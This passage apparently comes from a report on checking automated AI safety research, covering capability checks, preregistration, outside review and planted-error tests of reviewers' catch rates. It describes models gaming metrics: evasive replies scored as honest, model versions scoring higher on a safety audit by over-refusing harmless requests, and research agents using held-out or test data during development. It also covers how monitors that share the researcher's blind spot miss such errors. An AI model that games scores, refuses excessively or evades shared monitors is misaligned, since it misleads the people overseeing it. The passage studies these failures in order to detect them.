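In three additional runs, the agents optimised directly for the score on the Petri audit. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open-weight models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the third run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. These runs show that agents can improve an audit score on bigger models, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation than the main study because Petri was no longer a held-out test.

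### What the capability check could not detect

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the main study also tested every method on 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 math problems (GSM8K) and 200 instruction-following tests (IFEval). The evaluation program disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's.

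That rule is lenient. With 200 items, each interval extends 6 or 7 points either way, so a model can lose roughly 11 to 13 points before the intervals stop overlapping. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would have detected a loss of about 9 or 10 points, and comparing the models item by item could have detected even smaller losses.

The check let some losses through. The selected methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Any one of these losses could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain ten drops out of ten on the same benchmark. The chance of that would again be about one in a thousand if the ten were independent, though they are not entirely independent because they share the same prompts and some of the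 same models. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

To detect a 3-point loss with the same rule, the laboratory would need about 4,100 prompts per benchmark instead of 200. Adding prompts would not reveal losses in areas the three benchmarks do not measure, such as writing or medical knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have caused such losses.

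### A held-out task with the same misconception

In the honesty example, the success of a held-out test depends on whether its builder also treats evasions as honest:

| Held-out test | Result for the evasive model |
|---|---|
| 100 new prompts with the same scoring program | Passes |
| Legal questions, where only a lie counts against the model | Passes |
| The same training and scoring on a larger model | Passes if the larger model also learns to evade |
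| A benchmark that counts only direct, honest answers | Fails |
| Conversations in which users say whether they got a truthful answer | Fails |

The tests in the first three rows change the prompts, the domain and the model, and they would rule out memorisation. But they all still count a reply as honest unless it is a lie. Passing them would therefore add almost no evidence that the model is more honest, just as repeating the original experiment added almost none.

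The run on the 32-billion-parameter model shows how much such a flaw can matter. The highest-scoring version scored 48.0, more than twice the 21.6 of the best accepted version, but it refused too many harmless requests. The checks rejected 73 versions, 69 of them for this reason. The laboratory caught them because somebody had foreseen that a model could look safer by refusing more and had added a check for it. Without that check, the audit would have ranked those versions highest.

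A shared misconception is a particular concern in the main study because Claude models filled so many roles. Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved the code and the monitor that searched for cheating afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature and was both auditor and judge in Petri. If these models all classed a polite non-answer as honest, the researcher might train for it, the monitor approving the code would find no broken rule, and the judge would give it a good score. The search for cheating, which flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, would not help, because acting on a sincere misunderstanding of honesty isn't cheating.

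Other people had written the public benchmarks, and some of these grade answers with fixed rules instead of a model, so the study did not depend on Claude's judgement alone. Before using each benchmark, the team read about 25 examples and 25 model replies from it, partly to confirm that it elicited the intended behaviour. Reading replies takes little effort and can reveal a misconception that several tests share. In the honesty example, 15% of the untrained model's replies are evasions, so a person who read 25 random replies would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one evasion. To find the misconception, that person would still have to check how the scoring program had marked the evasion and disagree with the mark.

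## Combining the methods on one project and measuring what they catch

Every check described so far can pass the evasive model if the people or models behind the check share the researcher's idea of honesty. A laboratory can run several checks on one project in the hope that at least one exposes the error. How much this helps depends on how often the checks miss the same errors. It also depends on the order of the steps, because nobody can design an impartial test after seeing the results.

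### The honesty claim from start to finish

The laboratory starts work on the held-out test first, although it runs the test last. While the researcher is still trying out training methods, a person who sees none of its results writes 100 conversations in which a user needs a direct answer, along with a rule for scoring the replies. The laboratory stores both where the researcher cannot read them. Telling the researcher to leave the test alone would not be enough, since Lee and colleagues report that agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of their 135 papers.

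Once the researcher has chosen a method, it states its claim without mentioning the score: after training on this dataset, the model is more honest when a user presses it to say something false. The researcher also has to name a rival explanation that would raise the honesty score just as much. If it names evasion, it can count the honest answers and find the mistake on its own. But it may name memorisation instead, rule it out with new prompts, and become more confident in a false claim.

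The researcher then registers its prediction of a rise of at least 10 points over three runs, and a program freezes the record. The program should also check that the record is complete, because 128 of the papers in Lee and colleagues' study did not provide adequate files or records, such as the required plan with a timestamp from before the evaluation. Registration will expose evasion only if the researcher also predicts more honest answers.

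Meanwhile, a model from another family designs its own test without seeing the researcher's plan. It decides to count honest answers and writes that the claim fails unless the trained model gives at least 10 more of them per 100 prompts. This step would miss the error if the outside model copied the usual scoring rule from other papers.

After committing to its own design, the outsider reads the researcher's plan and looks for flaws. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a case in which such a review worked. The research team and reviewers from the same model family missed a confound in a preregistered study, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The study's own rules would have allowed the team to publish the flawed finding, but a model from another family caught the confound in the draft, and the team ran a new experiment.

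The laboratory runs the two experiments only at this point. The honesty score rises from 60 to 85, as the researcher predicted, while the number of honest answers stays at 45.

To find out why, the laboratory appoints one advocate to argue that honesty increased and another to argue that evasion did. Both already know the results on the old prompts, so their written agreement covers 100 new ones. Evasions rise and honest answers do not, so the evasion advocate is right. If the outsider had also missed evasion, there would have been no conflict to explain, and the advocates might have argued about memorisation. The program that sorts the replies into honest answers, evasions and lies can also mislabel polite non-answers as honest, so a person should check some of its labels against the replies.

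The last test uses the held-out conversations, and the trained model answers no more of them truthfully than the untrained one. This only confirms what the laboratory already knows. If every earlier step had missed the problem, this result would have been the first sign of it, provided that the test's scoring rule gives no credit for declining to answer.

### What the steps cost and which to drop

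The hours in this table are rough guesses for a project on a small model:

| Step | Can start after | Human hours | Agent hours | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the held-out test | Nothing | 8 | 0 | None |
| State the claim and a rival | The researcher's search | 0 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Register the prediction | The claim | 0.5 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Outsider's design and review | The claim | 0.5 | 2 | 2 hours, alongside registration |
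| Run both experiments | The frozen prediction and the outsider's design | 0 | 10 | Overnight |
| Advocates' agreement and experiment | Both results | 6 | 2 | 1 day |
| Held-out test | The advocates' result | 1 | 1 | 2 hours |

The total is 16 human hours, 17 agent hours and about two working days of delay. At the rates in the study by Chen and colleagues ($150 an hour for a researcher and about $4 for an agent), the human time costs $2,400 and the agent time about $68. This excludes the training runs, which for a large model could cost more than everything else.

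A project on a small budget should drop the advocates first. They take six hours, and in AutoCog's simulations a single neutral designer separated the theories about as well as two adversaries did. Next, it could replace the hand-written held-out test with an existing benchmark that has a different scoring rule, which might save seven hours.

The registered prediction and the outsider's design should stay, because together they take only an hour of human time. Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce analyses with almost no effort can produce attempts at refutation just as easily, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. Someone should still read about 25 of the replies, which takes perhaps half an hour.

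### Which method addresses which error

In the next table, "AI" means someone has measured the benefit on AI researchers or language models, "humans" means someone has measured it on human researchers, and "argued" means only reasoning supports it. A dash means the method does little about that error.

| Method | Chance | Selection after the fact | Overfitting | Wrong measure | Missing rival hypothesis |
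|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed refutation, including POPPER | AI | Argued | – | Argued | AI (number game) |
| Preregistration | Argued | Humans | – | – | – |
| Outsider's experiment | – | – | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Outsider's review of the plan | – | – | – | AI (planted flaws) | AI (planted flaws) |
| Adversarial collaboration | – | – | – | Argued | AI (simulations), humans (one project) |
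| Held-out task | Argued | Argued | AI | Argued | – |

The honesty example is a case of a wrong measure. The only measured evidence in that column comes from reviewing plans. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from prominent machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, producing 1,858 pairs. Some flawed copies measure something other than what the claim is about. Others change two things at once, so either one could explain the result.

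The team showed each pair to a model in both orders and asked which design was sounder. The best models picked the original both times for 78–79% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. A reviewer in a laboratory usually sees only one design, and judging a design on its own is harder. When models scored the designs separately, the best model, Claude Opus 5, gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

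The models often identified the flaw but accepted it as standard practice, or treated a detailed description as evidence of rigour. They did better when told that one design was flawed, and better still when told what kind of flaw to look for. A laboratory should therefore ask its outside reviewer specifically whether the measure matches the claim, rather than whether the plan is sound.

### Why catch rates do not multiply

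Suppose that four checks each catch half of all conceptual errors. If they miss errors independently, 0.5⁴, or about 6%, escape all four. Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to all of them because everyone involved shares the same misconception. Each check can still catch half of all errors by catching 5/7 of the visible ones. The share that escapes all four is then

0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)⁴ ≈ 0.305

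| Number of checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% |

More checks of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 30%. Each check catches 50% of errors in both columns, so a laboratory can tell which column applies to it only by running the checks on the same errors.

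The difference affects how much to trust a claim that passes. If 40% of claims rest on a conceptual error and sound claims always pass, a claim that passes all four checks has a 4% chance of being wrong with independent checks and a 17% chance with the shared blind spot.

Experiments with AI reviewers have found such floors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The eleven systems he lists each caught between 30 and 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93, missing 7. If the eleven had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all.

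All seven errors that nobody caught were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure. The evasion problem is also an omission, because the researcher's plan contains no false statement but lacks a count of honest answers.

In the *Tampered ML* experiment, three leading models all failed on 290 of the 1,858 pairs, or 16%. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on at most 3% of pairs, given their average accuracy. Part of the excess comes from the benchmark. The team had removed pairs that were easy for models, and when people checked a sample of the pairs that all three models failed, they confirmed a real flaw in only two-thirds.

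Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found that a larger share of defects escaped every reader in computer code. Models from six families read 110 defective programs, forty readings in all, and never flagged 32 of them (29%). Two models that rated the missed cases judged that in 25 of the 32, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected. If they were right, more readers would not have helped in those cases, and someone needed to clarify what the program was supposed to do.

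Checks that work in different ways can do better. Dong also put faults into 140 small data tables. A program based on the tables' documentation flagged 92 of them, and a model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if the two checks were independent. The model never noticed duplicated rows, but it correctly identified mixed units or swapped columns in 18 tables that the program had passed. For the honesty project, this suggests that a laboratory with one reviewer should add a person who reads replies before adding a second reviewer.

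Combining checks also combines their false alarms. In Dong's study of code, twenty readings by models from three families flagged 48% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. At those rates, if one program in five were defective, three out of four alarms would be false.

### Planting errors and counting catches

To measure catch rates, a laboratory needs research whose errors it already knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. A red team can have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers for others to find, or researchers can use problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. With planted errors, the procedure could be as follows:

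1. Collect finished projects that experts consider sound, and keep an unaltered copy of each.
2. Change one assumption in each project, rerun the experiment, and rewrite the analysis and conclusion to match.
3. Apply every method to the same projects, mixed with unaltered ones, without revealing which are which.
4. Count an error as caught if a reviewer describes it or if an experiment contradicts the false claim.
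5. Report the share of errors each method caught, its false alarms, and the errors that no method caught.

Rerunning the experiment matters because a planted error is too easy to find if it makes the records inconsistent. Dong tested a program that checks whether the numbers in a report match the results file and the log. It flagged all 49 reports with an inconsistency but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three. A model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. A conceptual error is even harder to find, since the code and the numbers may both be correct.

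To test whether an automated researcher can refute its own hypotheses, the laboratory has to give it a mistaken assumption before the research starts. For example, the laboratory could supply a benchmark that gives credit for evasion, without mentioning the flaw, and see whether the researcher finds it.

The unaltered projects are needed to measure false alarms, because a method that rejects everything would catch every error. Someone should check each alarm on these projects, since some will be justified. Dong's model auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean results, and eight of those had real defects that he had introduced by accident. Catch rates and false alarms also depend on the auditor's instructions. When Dong told the auditor to judge one step of a scientific program instead of the whole problem, the share of correct code it flagged fell from 69% to 36%, but its catch rate also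 fell, from 88% to 73%.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for much of this. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they used, graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and kept a clean copy of each paper. The best system on astrophysics papers caught 71% of the errors, and the best on machine learning papers caught 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. But these were errors a reader can locate in the text, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted source, and the benchmark does not test whether a paper's experiments could support its claim.

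A laboratory can test whether its methods catch selection after the fact by using a task where the claimed effect is known not to exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) sets up two such tasks, in which a researcher adjusts a language model's prompts until its output supports a false claim. The researcher then registers the prompts and repeats the analysis on the next model to be released, to see whether the output still supports the claim.

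Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 93 errors per method, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference if it is real). If both methods are tested on the same errors and miss them independently, about 96 errors in total are enough. If the methods disagree on only 30% of the errors, about 57 are enough. A set of 100 errors gives only a rough estimate of the floor, the share that every method misses. If every method misses the same seven, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%.

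Running the whole honesty procedure on 100 projects would take 1,600 human hours, or $240,000 at the rate above. A laboratory could instead run the automated steps on all 100 projects and the human steps on a random sample of them, but the estimate for the human steps would be less precise.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the five methods on one set of errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing two kinds of review. The team inserted errors into an agent-written paper and gave eight people an hour to look for them. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could also question an audit agent with access to the complete research record. Those with the audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of the others. With so few people, the true advantage could be much smaller or larger, but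 the result is a reason to give reviewers the full record. The team's audit agents also found an error that had not been inserted, in which a research agent gained access to the test data while developing a model.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A catch rate on planted errors depends on how hard the designer made them to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models quickly found the errors, and he made later versions harder, partly by deleting text. His best system's 71% catch rate therefore reflects his choices as well as the system's ability.

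Natural errors may be harder to find. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that a model could detect severe flaws that researchers had inserted into 100 sound research proposals, but was too lenient towards the subtler flaws that occur naturally in weak proposals. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark on which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. Models have improved since then, so the kind of error cannot explain the whole gap between 21% and 71%.

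A comparison between methods is more reliable than either method's absolute catch rate, but it still depends on the mix of errors in the test set. In the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. This is its main advantage, so it would compare better with the other systems on a set with many citation errors than on a set with none.

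Litvak considers correcting for the mix of errors. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of one kind and find five errors of that kind in real papers, the real papers probably contain about 50. The correction fails for the errors that matter most here, the kinds reviewers miss entirely, because there is no count to scale up.

Planting an error also requires someone to think of it first. A laboratory could not plant a scoring rule that credits evasion if people didn't already know about evasion. Research completed after the training cutoff avoids this problem because its mistakes arose naturally, and the model won't have seen the corrections in training. The laboratory could collect claims that later work overturned, apply each method to the project as it stood before the correction, and see which ones find the flaw. It would have to block web searches and find new cases whenever it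 adopted a model with a later cutoff. Its own unpublished failures would also work, as long as no model has trained on them.

Completed research has its own bias, because its known mistakes are the ones somebody found. Neither kind of test includes errors that nobody has recognised yet, so the true floor is probably higher than the one a laboratory measures.
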